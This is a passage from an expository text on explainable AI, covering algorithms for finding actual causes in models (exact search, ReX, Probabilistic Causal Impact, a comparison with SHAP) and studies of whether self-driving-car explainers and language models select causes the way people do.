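Mothilal and Tan's check is useful for any background. It first changes only the top-ranked features, to values that real cases have, then holds those features at their original values and changes the rest. If the output stays the same in the first test and changes easily in the second, the top-ranked features are neither necessary nor sufficient for the decision they are supposed to explain.

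## Finding actual causes in large models

The three-box game has only eight possible draws, so anyone can find its actual causes by hand. In a larger model, an exact search has to check every combination of a set of variables that might be the cause, other values for that set, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.

### Why exact search is expensive

Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features, some of which affect others. In each test, the search either switches a feature as part of the candidate cause, holds it at its actual value, or lets it follow its equation. Three options per feature make 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.49 billion. If each feature had ten possible values, there would be eleven options per feature and about 6.7 × 10²⁰ combinations. In the two-layer model of a classifier, there is nothing useful to hold fixed, so only about a million sets of features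 remain. This smaller search is one attraction of treating inputs as independent.

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) points out that deciding whether an event is an actual cause is NP-complete. Running the model once is enough to check a given witness, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Requiring that a cause have no unnecessary parts adds work, because it means ruling out every witness for every smaller set.

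Some models are much easier than the worst case. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give a fast algorithm for responsibility in logical formulae that mention each variable only once. The first pass works upwards from the variables and counts the fewest changes that would reverse each part of the formula. The second pass works back down and adds up the other changes needed before each variable would matter. In "A and (B and C)" with all three false, reversing the bracket takes two changes and reversing the whole formula takes three, so each variable has a responsibility of 1/3. The running time is proportional to the length of the formula. The algorithm doesn't cover the rule of the three-box game, because no formula for "at least two of three" mentions each ball only once. For formulae that repeat a variable, the researchers try every combination of values.

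### Exact search when inputs affect one another

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) keep the search exact but rule out many combinations at once. They explain the output of a neural network whose inputs affect one another according to a known causal model. In their example, a bank's network estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan, and 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, a negative cash flow, no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network estimates the risk at 0.66.

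With low expenses, the risk would be 0.41, so the high expenses are a cause by themselves. For this applicant, the model's equations imply that removing the negative cash flow would lead to unsecured exposure, and the risk would stay high. But if we hold unsecured exposure at "no", removing the negative cash flow makes the applicant low-risk, so it is also a cause.

For each candidate cause, the algorithm starts without deciding which of the other variables to hold fixed. It computes an interval that is certain to contain the network's output whichever ones are held fixed. If the whole interval is at 0.5 or above, no witness exists and the algorithm discards the candidate. If the whole interval is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise the algorithm picks one undecided variable and computes two narrower intervals, one for holding it fixed and one for not. It tries small candidates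 first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found.

Strobel and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every cause, with a smallest witness for each. On randomly generated models, it finished every run with up to 28 variables within the three-minute limit, even though 28 variables allow 3²⁸ (about 2.3 × 10¹³) combinations. Most runs with 32 variables timed out. With 20 variables, its median time was 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for trying every combination. The procedure works only for yes-or-no variables, and somebody has to supply the causal model.

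They also applied the algorithm to a network that flags households for error reviews in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, using a causal model based on the programme's regulations. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious according to the causal model. Even 23 correct causes are far too many to tell a household about. The test covered only 11 cases, but assuming independence also did badly in the random models, where it recovered just a third of the true minimal causes.

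### Approximate search with adjustable precision

Reyd and colleagues give up the guarantee of finding every cause so that running time grows much more slowly. Their basic algorithm, a beam search, starts with changes to single variables. It scores each change by how close it comes to cancelling the outcome, keeps the most promising, and extends those one variable at a time. A change that cancels the outcome need not be extended, because any added variables would be unnecessary. Keeping more candidates at each step makes the search slower but more complete.

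Two further algorithms save time. One uses the causal graph to divide the search into smaller ones, which provably preserves the solutions. The other is for models that involve chance, and uses its trial runs to test the changes whose effects are still uncertain. Unlike earlier solvers, these methods can handle variables with more than two values and don't require the model's equations.

Someone has to design the score that guides the search. In the three-ball win, a count of the remaining coloured balls would work well. If the score showed only "win" or "lose", every change to a single ball would look equally useless. With hundreds of features, a search using such a score could drop one feature of an important pair at the first step.

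In the researchers' own experiments, the basic algorithm approximated the full set of causes, and the other two improved the approximation in most cases. Strobel and colleagues later used the method as a baseline on their random models. Its median time was under three seconds with up to 10 variables, but it ran out of time in most runs with 14. That comparison comes from a competitor and uses different models, so it mainly shows that a method that is fast on one family of problems may not be fast on another.

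### ReX: masking parts of an image

A photograph has far too many pixels for any of these searches. Chockler and colleagues therefore built ReX, which looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for a network to give the same label when a fixed masking value replaces all the others. It has five steps:

1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random, and run the network with each combination of them masked.
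2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles one must mask before masking this one changes the label.
3. Cut up the rectangles that matter in the same way, while leaving visible any others they depend on. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same.
4. Repeat with 20 different starting cuts and average the scores for each pixel.
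5. Mask the whole image, then uncover pixels in order of their scores until the original label returns.

The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The saving depends on the assumption that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. That assumption could fail for an image altered to fool the network, but Chockler and colleagues say they have not seen this happen in practice.

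Step 2 applies the usual formula for responsibility, with masking as the only change. The paper's formal definition differs slightly, dividing 1 by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. With a black ball as the mask in the three-box game, the formula and the definition both give every draw a responsibility of 1/2 in the three-ball win. In the two-ball win, the low and middle draws each get 1 from the formula but 1/2 from the definition.

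Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on three image networks. They applied step 5 to every tool's ranking to make the explanation sizes comparable. The table gives the average share of the image that each tool's explanations needed for ImageNet pictures. KernelSHAP is a common way to estimate SHAP scores, and Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
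|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about six seconds per image. Its explanations are small, which shows that it ranks useful pixels first. Nobody knows the true responsibility scores, so this doesn't show that ReX's scores are right. Results were mixed when the explanations were compared with outlines that people had drawn around the objects. On one set of photographs, 64% of an average ReX explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the outline, about twice the share for any other tool. On another set the figure was 62%, below Grad-CAM's 67% and LIME's 65%.

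Many images also have more than one sufficient set of pixels. The researchers extracted four from one photograph of a starfish, each enough on its own to produce the label "starfish". The label is therefore overdetermined, and a user shown only the first explanation would not know this.

### Checking the methods where the true answer is known

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues tested explanation methods on logical formulae, for which they could compute the true responsibilities. They generated ten random formulae of each size from 3 to 10 variables and trained a neural network to predict each one perfectly. They then compared each method's scores with the true responsibilities for every possible input.

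The paper's own method, B-ReX, adapts ReX to tabular data. It groups the inputs into blocks, masks blocks by marking their values as "unassigned", and divides the blocks that matter. It uses the scores so far to put important inputs into different blocks. The table shows each method's average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the true responsibilities for formulae with ten variables, where 0 is a perfect match. DeepLift and integrated gradients use information from inside the network.

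| Method | Only "and" and "or" | Also "not" and "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

Shapley values work poorly on formulae with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one side is true. Making one side true can raise or lower the output, depending on the other side, so an average over many inputs can hide how much that side mattered in the actual case.

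The test favours B-ReX because B-ReX estimates responsibility, which the test treats as the right answer. SHAP estimates a different quantity, so its values can be far from responsibility even when they are calculated correctly. As the three-ball win showed, even results that matched responsibility perfectly could differ from people's judgements.

### Probabilistic Causal Impact: averaging over witnesses

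The Halpern-Pearl definition requires only that some witness exist. Probabilistic Causal Impact, or PCI, which Urbaniak and colleagues introduced, measures how often randomly chosen changes reverse the outcome. This makes it a problem of estimation, and the user can decide how much computing time to spend on it. The user has to make three choices:

- The *variable selection distribution*, Γ, sets the probability of drawing each combination of a candidate cause C and a set T of variables to hold fixed.
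- The *alternative-value distribution*, Δ, supplies new values for the candidate causes. It must never return the complete set of actual values.
- The *impact function*, ci, turns the resulting outcomes into a number.

To score a feature X, the algorithm first draws the model's chance events, then draws a C that contains X, a T, and the alternative values. It runs the model twice with the same chance events, holding T at its actual values both times. In the first run C keeps its actual values, which gives an outcome Yˢ. In the second run C takes the alternative values, which gives an outcome Yⁿ. If y* is the actual outcome, the score is

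PCI(X) = Pr(X ∈ C) × average of ci(Yˢ, Yⁿ, y*).

For a yes-or-no outcome, ci can be 1 if Yˢ matches the actual outcome and Yⁿ does not, and 0 otherwise, so a cause scores higher for being both sufficient and necessary. For a numerical outcome, ci can be |Yⁿ − y*| − |Yˢ − y*|.

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, with the chance events fixed, every actual cause has a positive score under certain conditions. Γ must give positive probability to every permitted combination of C and T, and Δ to every alternative set of values. No suspected feature may be completely determined by the others. For continuous variables, the model's equations must also be continuous, and the witness must not lie on the boundary between the two outcomes. The converse requires minimality. A set with a positive score is an actual cause if no smaller part of it has a positive score.

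The correspondence holds for sets of features, but a single feature can still score above 0 without being part of any actual cause. For example, Alice applies to the original Old Boys' Club Bank, which checks only men's credit and turns all women away. Suppose Γ is equally likely to draw her gender, her credit or both, and holds "failed check" fixed half the time. Her gender then scores 1/2 and her credit 1/3, although her credit is not part of any actual cause. Her credit scores above 0 because changing both features gets her the loan, and PCI counts that success towards each of them. If C may contain only one feature, her gender scores 1/4 and her credit 0.

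### How far the sampling reaches

One test used a model for which the correct answers were known. The model included a simple cause, an overdetermined outcome, a preempted cause and an irrelevant feature. PCI agreed with actual causality on all ten checks, though a difference between scores only had to exceed the sampling noise to pass, so it could be small.

Another test measured speed, allowing an hour for each problem size. Trying every combination ran out of time at about 17 variables, while PCI, with an impact function that used only necessity, continued to between roughly 73 and 145. The paper's introduction gives a correct-attribution rate of 0.85 for up to 89 variables, but a later summary puts the rate above 0.85 only up to about 60. Exact methods can get past 17 variables if they don't try every combination. Strobel and colleagues' exact search reached 28 in less time, though on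 different problems.

PCI can also handle outcomes that develop over time. In a simulated epidemic, the but-for test could not separate the effects of a lockdown and of masks. PCI gave the lockdown about twice as much responsibility as masks, and ranked it first in 18 of 20 simulated histories. Urbaniak and colleagues also ran PCI on a commercial model that estimates property values. SHAP gave nearly all the credit to a few variables near the end of the calculation, while PCI gave more to the earlier variables that influenced them. Nobody knows the right answer for that model, so this test shows only that PCI can run on it.

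### Why SHAP misreads Alice's refusal

For the comparison with SHAP, Urbaniak and colleagues add chance to the bank's rules. The bank now checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It accepts 5% of the men who fail the check and rejects 10% of the women who pass. Half of all applicants are women, and half have good credit. The bank again rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit.

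SHAP starts from how often different groups get loans. The rate is 28.1% for all applicants, 9% for women, 2.25% for people with bad credit, and zero for women with bad credit. Averaging over the two orders in which one could learn the facts about Alice gives these contributions to her refusal:

gender: ½(0.281 − 0.09) + ½(0.0225 − 0) = 0.107

credit: ½(0.281 − 0.0225) + ½(0.09 − 0) = 0.174.

Bad credit gets the higher score because it lowers the approval rate more across the whole population. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the bank looked at Alice's credit. Causal SHAP gives the same scores, since neither gender nor credit affects the other.

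Adding "failed check" to the list of features doesn't solve the problem. Causal SHAP then assigns 0.097 to Alice's gender, 0.176 to her credit and 0.007 to the failed check. A version of SHAP that draws each feature separately can't be computed, because it requires the approval rate for people who have good credit and failed the credit check, and there are no such people.

PCI can separate the two features because it sometimes holds "failed check" fixed. In 70% of the circumstances that the model allows, the bank would check Alice as a man but not as a woman. These are the chances of a loan in those circumstances after each change.

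| Changed | Held fixed | Chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | nothing | 0.05 |
| Gender | she did not fail a check | 1 |
| Credit | nothing | 0 |
| Credit | she did not fail a check | 0 |
| Both | nothing | 1 |
| Both | she did not fail a check | 1 |

Holding the fact fixed raises the first chance from 0.05 to 1 but does not raise the chance for credit. Averaging over all the circumstances gives the PCI scores below, with the figures Urbaniak and colleagues print in brackets. Their figures include the two-thirds chance of drawing each feature as a factor twice, while their definition includes it only once, but the order is the same.

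| Method | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and causal SHAP | 0.107 | 0.174 |
| PCI, nothing held fixed | 0.315 (0.210) | 0.360 (0.240) |
| PCI, "failed check" held fixed half the time | 0.394 (0.263) | 0.298 (0.199) |

Credit still has a sizeable score, partly because the calculation includes circumstances in which the bank does check Alice. The rest comes from changing both features together. If each candidate cause may contain only one feature, the scores are 0.189 for gender and 0.045 for credit, which separates the two much more clearly. The ranking also depends on the user's choice of Γ. Gender, the right answer, comes first only if "failed check" is held fixed at least about 16% of the time. Below that, credit comes first again.

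Urbaniak and colleagues also criticize SHAP for giving gender a score of the same size, 0.107, for Alice and for Bob, whom the bank refused after he failed the check. This objection is weaker because the scores have opposite signs. Being a woman made Alice's refusal more likely, while being a man made Bob's less likely.

### How sampling can fail

The first danger is that sampling will miss a rare witness, a set of variables that, when held fixed, reveals that the outcome depends on the candidate. Suppose ten variables could be held fixed, and only one of the 1,024 possible sets is a witness. If all the sets are equally likely to be drawn, a thousand draws will miss the witness 38% of the time. With 20 variables and still only one witness, they will miss it 99.9% of the time. Repeating the analysis would expose the problem with ten variables, because the cause's score would be zero in some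 runs and positive in others. With 20, nearly every run would wrongly give a score of zero.

Drawing only small sets of variables to hold fixed helps if a small witness exists, as it did in the speed test. If none exists, drawing more small sets can't correct the error. An exact search on a smaller version of the model could reveal this problem.

The score stays low even when sampling finds a rare witness. Urbaniak and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the witness involves a freak event, such as the burning squirrel that sets fire to the petrol station. But a witness can also be rare under Γ just because it requires holding five particular facts fixed, and those facts may all be ordinary.

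A wrong causal model is harder to detect. If an analyst modelled the Old Boys' Club Bank as if it were the second bank described earlier, which considers credit first, the model would predict every decision correctly but wrongly attribute the decision about Alice to her credit. Drawing more samples would make the wrong score more precise. Only records of the bank's internal steps could reveal the error, for example by showing that a credit check implied by the model never took place.

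Urbaniak and colleagues average over the models that fit the data, which can represent this uncertainty if the analyst has included both banks among those models. But if both banks are equally likely and the analyst can hold each bank's internal check fixed, Alice's gender and credit get the same average score, which is wrong for either bank. The spread of the scores would be more informative than their average.

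Masking can fail because the mask is unusual or because it resembles what is being explained. If a network gives a completely masked image the same label as the original, ReX's explanation is the empty set. The same would happen in the three-box game if the mask were a coloured ball, since three masked balls would win. A less obvious sign of failure is an explanation that changes with the colour of the mask. A network that has never seen a photograph with 97% of it covered may also respond to the covering, so repeating the analysis with a different kind of replacement, such as patches from other pictures, is worthwhile.

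### Where normality comes back in

The definition that these methods approximate does not include what is normal, but several of their settings introduce it indirectly. A mask value represents what an image would contain if part of it were missing. Γ determines which facts the analysis usually treats as given. The distribution of chance events gives ordinary circumstances more weight than strange ones.

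Δ has the most direct effect, because it determines which alternatives count as likely. Urbaniak and colleagues usually draw alternatives from the causal model, given the actual values of earlier variables. They acknowledge that this follows the same intuition as research on normality. For a continuous feature such as income, they also exclude values within a user-chosen distance of the actual one. If the feature is normally distributed and its actual value is average, excluding everything within half a standard deviation removes 38% of the distribution.

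The three-box game shows how much the scores can depend on Δ. Suppose Γ is equally likely to draw any of the seven non-empty sets of balls, and the other balls stay as they were. One version of Δ switches the colour of every ball in the set. Another, which PCI's definition also permits, draws from the actual boxes and excludes only the exact combination the player drew. The scores are for the low, middle and high draws, in that order.

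| Method | Three-ball win | Two-ball win |
|---|---|---|
| ReX's formula, black ball as mask | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0 |
| PCI, colours switched | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |
| PCI, balls drawn from the boxes | 0.150, 0.146, 0.084 | 0.354, 0.286, 0.082 |

Switching the colours ignores what the boxes contain and produces the same ties as responsibility. Drawing from the boxes breaks the ties in favour of the rarer draws, although the rule of the game and the rest of the method stay the same. This order matches people's ratings for the two-ball win but not for the three-ball win, where it puts the low draw just ahead of the middle one, as SHAP does.

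## Getting a machine to select causes as people do

Neither SHAP nor Probabilistic Causal Impact ranks the draws in the three-ball win as people do. To make software select causes as people do, researchers have tried computing the choice with a model from psychology, asking people which features they care about, and asking a language model.

### Explaining a self-driving car by simulation

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that answers passengers' questions about a self-driving car. Its method for selecting causes is based on the counterfactual effect size model. CEMA uses a simulator to predict how a scene could continue from any moment, because a causal model of traffic would need equations for every vehicle and would soon go out of date.

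In one scene, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. If a passenger asks why, CEMA goes through these steps:

1. Rewind the scene to a moment before the lane change.
2. Simulate 100 ways it could have continued, drawing the other vehicles' destinations and paths from the predictions of the car's own planning software.
3. Record whether the car changed lanes in each one, and how it did on the things the planner cares about, such as collisions and time to the destination.
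4. To find a purpose, compare the average results with and without the lane change, and pick the largest difference.
5. To find causes in the traffic, describe each simulation by yes-or-no features, such as "the other vehicle is slower than us". Then fit a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from them, and pick the features with the largest weights.

CEMA repeats the fifth step for the stretches before and after the lane change, because the other vehicle mattered first for cutting in and later for braking. The passenger learns that changing lanes will save time. If they ask why, they learn that the other vehicle will be slower.

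The other three scenes involve a junction, a roundabout, and a queue in which one driver stops to leave a gap. The planner's designers had explained all four scenes in an earlier paper, and CEMA's answers agreed with theirs. The answers still agreed when the researchers added irrelevant traffic, up to 20 vehicles and 180 features in the lane-change scene. This is good evidence that CEMA finds what the planner responds to, but weaker evidence about how ordinary people select causes, because the designers knew how the planner worked.

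CEMA's score also differs from the one that matched people's ratings in the three-box game. Rewinding the game erases the draws, so CEMA would simulate the same rounds after the three-ball win as after the two-ball win. Its weights for the boxes would therefore be the same for both wins, although people's choice changed. The weights would also depend on the strength of the penalty that stops a logistic regression's weights from growing without limit. A very light penalty, with enough simulations, gives the three boxes equal weights whatever they contain, while a very heavy one gives the middle box the largest weight.

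The first problem is milder in traffic, because everything before the rewinding point stays as it was. But the researchers count it as a strength that the weights hardly changed as they made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour closer to uniform. People's judgements depend on how likely each event was, so a method that barely responds to those probabilities may be leaving out normality.

### Whether people like the explanations

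In the user study, 54 people watched animations of the scenes and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations and the better human ones on a scale from 1 to 5. CEMA's averaged about 3.3 and the human ones about 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. CEMA's lead was statistically significant when the survey did not mark which explanations came from the car.

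Trust was only slightly higher among people who had seen explanations. Their average agreement with the statement that they feel safe relying on a self-driving car was 2.58 out of 5, compared with 2.43 among people who answered before seeing any. Several participants said they would have preferred more cautious driving, and explanations don't change how the car drives.

These ratings measure how much people liked an explanation, and someone can like an explanation that names a cause they would not have picked. A later study, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), looked more closely at what people look for in explanations. In it, 382 new raters judged explanations of 14 scenes. The people who wrote them had answered separate questions about why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it,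 and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently.

Raters judged explanations that gave a purpose to be significantly better than counterfactual ones. How much an explanation seemed to be about a purpose was also the best predictor of its rated quality and trustworthiness. People were as likely to mention a self-driving car's mental states as a human driver's.

Earlier studies had found an advantage for counterfactual explanations. In one by Celar and Byrne, people were more satisfied when told that a driver would have been under the alcohol limit after three drinks than when told that five drinks had put the driver over it. The results may differ because the program in that study applied a simple rule, whereas people may think of a car in traffic as an agent with goals. The wording of the question may also have contributed. If a car stops for pedestrians, one can say that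 it would not have stopped if they had not been there, or that it would have hit them if it had not stopped. Only the second gives the car's reason, but the question asked about changing the scene, which encouraged answers of the first kind.

This is awkward for an explainer that takes its method from games with coloured balls, where there are no purposes to choose. CEMA does compute purposes, but separately from causes in the traffic and on a different scale, so it doesn't determine which of the two a passenger would rather hear. Purposes do fit Quillien's idea that people prefer portable causes, since a driver who intends to get home will still get there by another road if the usual one is closed.

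### Asking people which features to show

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from an ordinary feature attribution and learn from people which parts of it to show. They suggest keeping features that the recipient would find relevant, would find abnormal, or could change. "Abnormal" here means that the recipient would be surprised to learn that the model used the feature, whereas the experiments on norms varied whether an event was itself unusual or forbidden.

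Their two experiments test only relevance. The task was to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, with help from a language model that the researchers trained on just 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. LIME picked the ten words that contributed most to each prediction, and the display highlighted them. People first indicated which words mattered in ten sample reviews. A second, small model learned from their answers to predict which other words they would consider relevant, and the display greyed out the rest.

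In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews. Those in the selective conditions, who had trained the filter themselves, felt that they understood the model better and found it more useful, but they were not significantly more accurate. People who trained the filter by criticising the model's highlighted words approved about 52 different words on average, while those who had to write down their own gave about 11, mostly positive ones. Filters trained on the shorter lists often greyed out words as informative as "best".

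The second experiment had 161 participants and used a single filter trained on the combined answers of earlier participants. On randomly chosen reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. They also reduced how often people followed the model when it was wrong, from 44.4% to 31.5%. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because selective explanations did not significantly improve results on the 20 reviews from the first experiment, and mistakes on that set had been concentrated in two reviews.

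The filter keeps or hides each word based on its general meaning, so it treats "waste" the same way in every review. A similar filter for the three-box game would learn which boxes people care about and apply that to every round, so it could not switch from the middle draw to the low one. Lai and colleagues show that people can make better decisions when software hides what they consider irrelevant. They did not test whether people would call the remaining words the cause of the prediction.

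### Asking a language model for the verdict

Language models are trained on many human explanations, so they might have learned to select causes as people do without being programmed to. The CEMA researchers tried ChatGPT as a comparison but gave up because its answers were inconsistent and only sometimes correct. More systematic tests use stories from the psychological literature. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are of interest mainly for what the tests measured.

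In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 stories from 20 papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. In one, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed to get on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. People tend to say yes when asked whether Billy caused it to break. Across all the stories, people mostly said yes to 48, mostly said no to 50, and were split on the other 46.

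To count as agreeing with people, a model had to give the majority's answer or show a similar split. GPT-4 did best, with 43.1% agreement, while random guessing among three answers would get about 33%. But an older GPT-3.5 model was better than GPT-4 at telling the clear "yes" stories from the clear "no" ones, scoring 0.67 against 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, reused 142 of these stories. This time the instructions were to give the answer most people would give, or "Ambiguous" if people would split about evenly. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 45% right.

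| People's answer | Stories | Gemini 2.0 Flash correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 38 |
| No | 49 | 25 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 1 |

The model was right about 65% of the stories with a clear answer but almost never identified the stories that split people. Some of those splits may be due to the small sample, though. A story counts as ambiguous if between 10 and 15 of the 25 people said yes. Even if 65% of the population would say yes, a sample of 25 would put the story in the ambiguous group about 37% of the time.

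Longer reasoning did not help on the full causal task, which adds 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both scored 54% on it, whereas on multistep arithmetic GPT-4o scored 5.5% and o3-mini scored 73%.

Kazemi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes failed to account for norms. In one story, also used by Kominsky and colleagues, Alice and Zoe log in at the same time, which unexpectedly deletes some dangerous emails. Only Alice is allowed to log in that morning. People tend to say that Zoe caused the deletion and Alice did not. Gemini's answer was that Alice did, because the deletion also required her login. That is correct by the but-for test, so Gemini's mistake was in selecting among the causes.

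### Having the model fill in the factors

If a model applies the but-for test and stops there, one remedy is to spell out the remaining steps. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, do this with a method called HCR-Reasoner. A language model first lists the events in a story and their order. For each possible cause, it then decides whether the event meets the Halpern-Pearl definition, whether it was necessary, whether it was sufficient, whether it broke a norm, and whether somebody acted knowingly to bring about a bad outcome. A fixed set of rules turns these answers into a yes or a no:

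- An event that was both necessary and sufficient is a cause.
- If several events were each enough, the rules compare their timing. If they were simultaneous, an event is a cause only if no other bears more responsibility, which the language model judges from norms and intentions.
- If the outcome needed several events together, an event is a cause if it broke a norm or was intentional in the sense above. Otherwise it is a cause only if its place in the order gives it more responsibility than any other.

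The rules give the right answers for Alice and Zoe. The deletion needed both logins and Zoe broke the policy, so the rules select her as a cause. They do not select Alice, because she broke no rule, could not have foreseen the result and logged in at the same time as Zoe.

On an older set of 187 stories, 46 of them about intentions, the method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 66.8% to 75.5%. The average person scored 69.6%. The right answer for each story is the one the majority gave, so anyone who sides with the minority on a divided story gets it wrong. GPT-4's higher score therefore does not make it better than people at judging causes.

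The researchers also built a larger test of 1,093 stories, most of them GPT-4o's rewrites of 155 originals. GPT-4's score on it rose from 63.8% to 71.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the fixed rules, since the score reached only 64.3% when the model filled in the factors and then gave its own verdict. However, the researchers had checked the rewritten stories by running the same rules on the correct factors, and every story passed. The larger test therefore measures how well a model fills in the factors, but it can't show that the rules are right.

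### The right answer for a different reason

A model can agree with people on most cases and still respond to different things. Suppose people say that a rule-breaker caused the outcome 60% of the time and a rule-follower 30% of the time, while a model gives that answer 90% and 60% of the time. Both rates differ by 30 percentage points, so the model is as sensitive to the rule as people are, but it will often disagree with them. A model that ignored the rule and always answered no would agree with most people about the rule-followers.

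HCR-Reasoner's answer about Alice matches people's judgments but isn't sensitive to the same facts. Kominsky and colleagues found supersession in this story, with lower ratings for the person in Alice's role when the other person had broken a rule. HCR-Reasoner's answer for Alice is no whether or not Zoe has permission, because its rules for judging Alice don't take Zoe's conduct into account.

The rule for events that were each enough to produce the outcome probably errs in the opposite direction. If the language model rates a rule-breaker as more responsible, as one would expect, then breaking a rule makes someone more likely to count as a cause. In such cases people instead treat a rule-breaker as less of a cause, an effect called abnormal deflation. The rules also differ from people's judgments in the three-box game. Under a strict reading of the rules, no single draw caused the three-ball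 win. In the two-ball win, the low draw counts as a cause if its rarity counts as breaking a norm, but the middle draw does not, although people also rated it fairly highly.

Nie and colleagues separately tested sensitivity to features of each story, such as whether the outcome needed one event or several, whether an event was normal, and whether somebody acted or failed to act. Two experts had marked these features, and the researchers estimated how much each one affected people's answers and each model's answers. Newer models agreed more with people overall, but all of them weighted the features quite differently from people. Zhang and colleagues tested which inferred factors affected whether the final answer was correct. GPT-4 had the highest score but relied heavily on necessity and made little use of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Only two models used the factors largely as intended.

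A more recent comparison covers over 20 models, though it concerns inference rather than selection. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave the models questions about two independent causes of one effect, which 48 students had also answered. If the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely. People lowered their estimates only a little, and most models lowered theirs much more. When people knew nothing about the effect, they still let the presence of one cause affect their estimate of the other, but most models did not. Even so, correlations between the models' answers and people's reached about 0.85.

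Dettki and colleagues suggest that people allow for unmentioned causes, while most models treat the stated causes as nearly the only ones. By the usual standards, the models often reasoned better than people did. If such a model simply gives its own answer, it may be poor at predicting which cause people would pick.

| Test | Does it measure agreement with people's choice of cause? | Does it measure sensitivity to the same factors? |
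|---|---|---|
| CEMA and the designers' explanations | only with experts, in four scenes | no |
| Ratings of CEMA's explanations | no, only how much people liked them | no |
| Film reviews | no, only the effect on decisions | no |
| *MoCa*, agreement score | yes | no |
| *MoCa*, effect of each feature | no | yes |
| *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* | yes | only through single examples |
| HCR-Reasoner | yes | partly, by what made answers correct |
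| Questions about two causes | no | yes, for probability judgements |

Researchers could test both at once by changing one sentence of a story and asking again, as the psychologists did. If a model selects causes as people do, its answer about Alice should change when Zoe gets permission to log in.

### When people's choice and the model's behaviour disagree

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode and partly because of her low savings. Most people would call her low savings the cause. An explanation algorithm that can give only one reason has to select either the postcode or the savings.

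The case for citing her savings is that they are a real cause, she can understand them, and she may be able to increase them. Listeners also draw conclusions from the cause they hear, and they expect the explainer to have chosen it as a person would. The study of film reviews is the best evidence that this kind of selection can help, because people made fewer mistakes when the display showed mainly the words they cared about.

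The argument for showing the postcode is that it may stand in for race, so somebody needs to know about it. A filter trained on what loan officers find relevant could hide it indefinitely. The film reviews also support showing such inputs. The model had treated words such as "this" and "to" as signs of a negative review, and the filter greyed them out. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. People judged the reviews better partly because the display made the model's reasoning look more sensible than it was. They also felt that they understood the model better, but an engineer trying to repair it would have needed to know about "this" and "to".

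Much of the conflict disappears if the explainer first finds the features that the output really depends on, and only then ranks them as people would. In the three-ball win, it could then name either the low draw or the middle one, since both contributed. But it may still leave out the postcode, which can be a real cause and rank second. For someone checking the model for bias or errors, the explainer should therefore show the full attribution and use people's preferences only to highlight parts of it, as Lai and colleagues recommend where faithfulness to the model is critical. For an applicant, one real cause that she can change may be enough, provided she can also see what else counted.

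An explanation that names something the output did not depend on cannot be defended in this way, however natural it sounds. The risk is greatest with explanations that cite a purpose, because people especially like them. CEMA's explanation that the car changed lanes to save time refers to a quantity that the planner uses. A language model could generate an equally appealing purpose for a network that has no planner, and user ratings alone would not distinguish the two explanations.

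## Telling a person the cause and checking what they conclude

An explanation can name a real cause and still leave a false impression, because people infer more from it than that the cause mattered. Suppose a woman has to pass two tests, anatomy and physiology, to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she knew one subject well and the other badly, but not which was which. If the woman says she got in because she passed anatomy, her flatmate will probably guess that anatomy was the subject she knew badly.

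### What a named cause gives away

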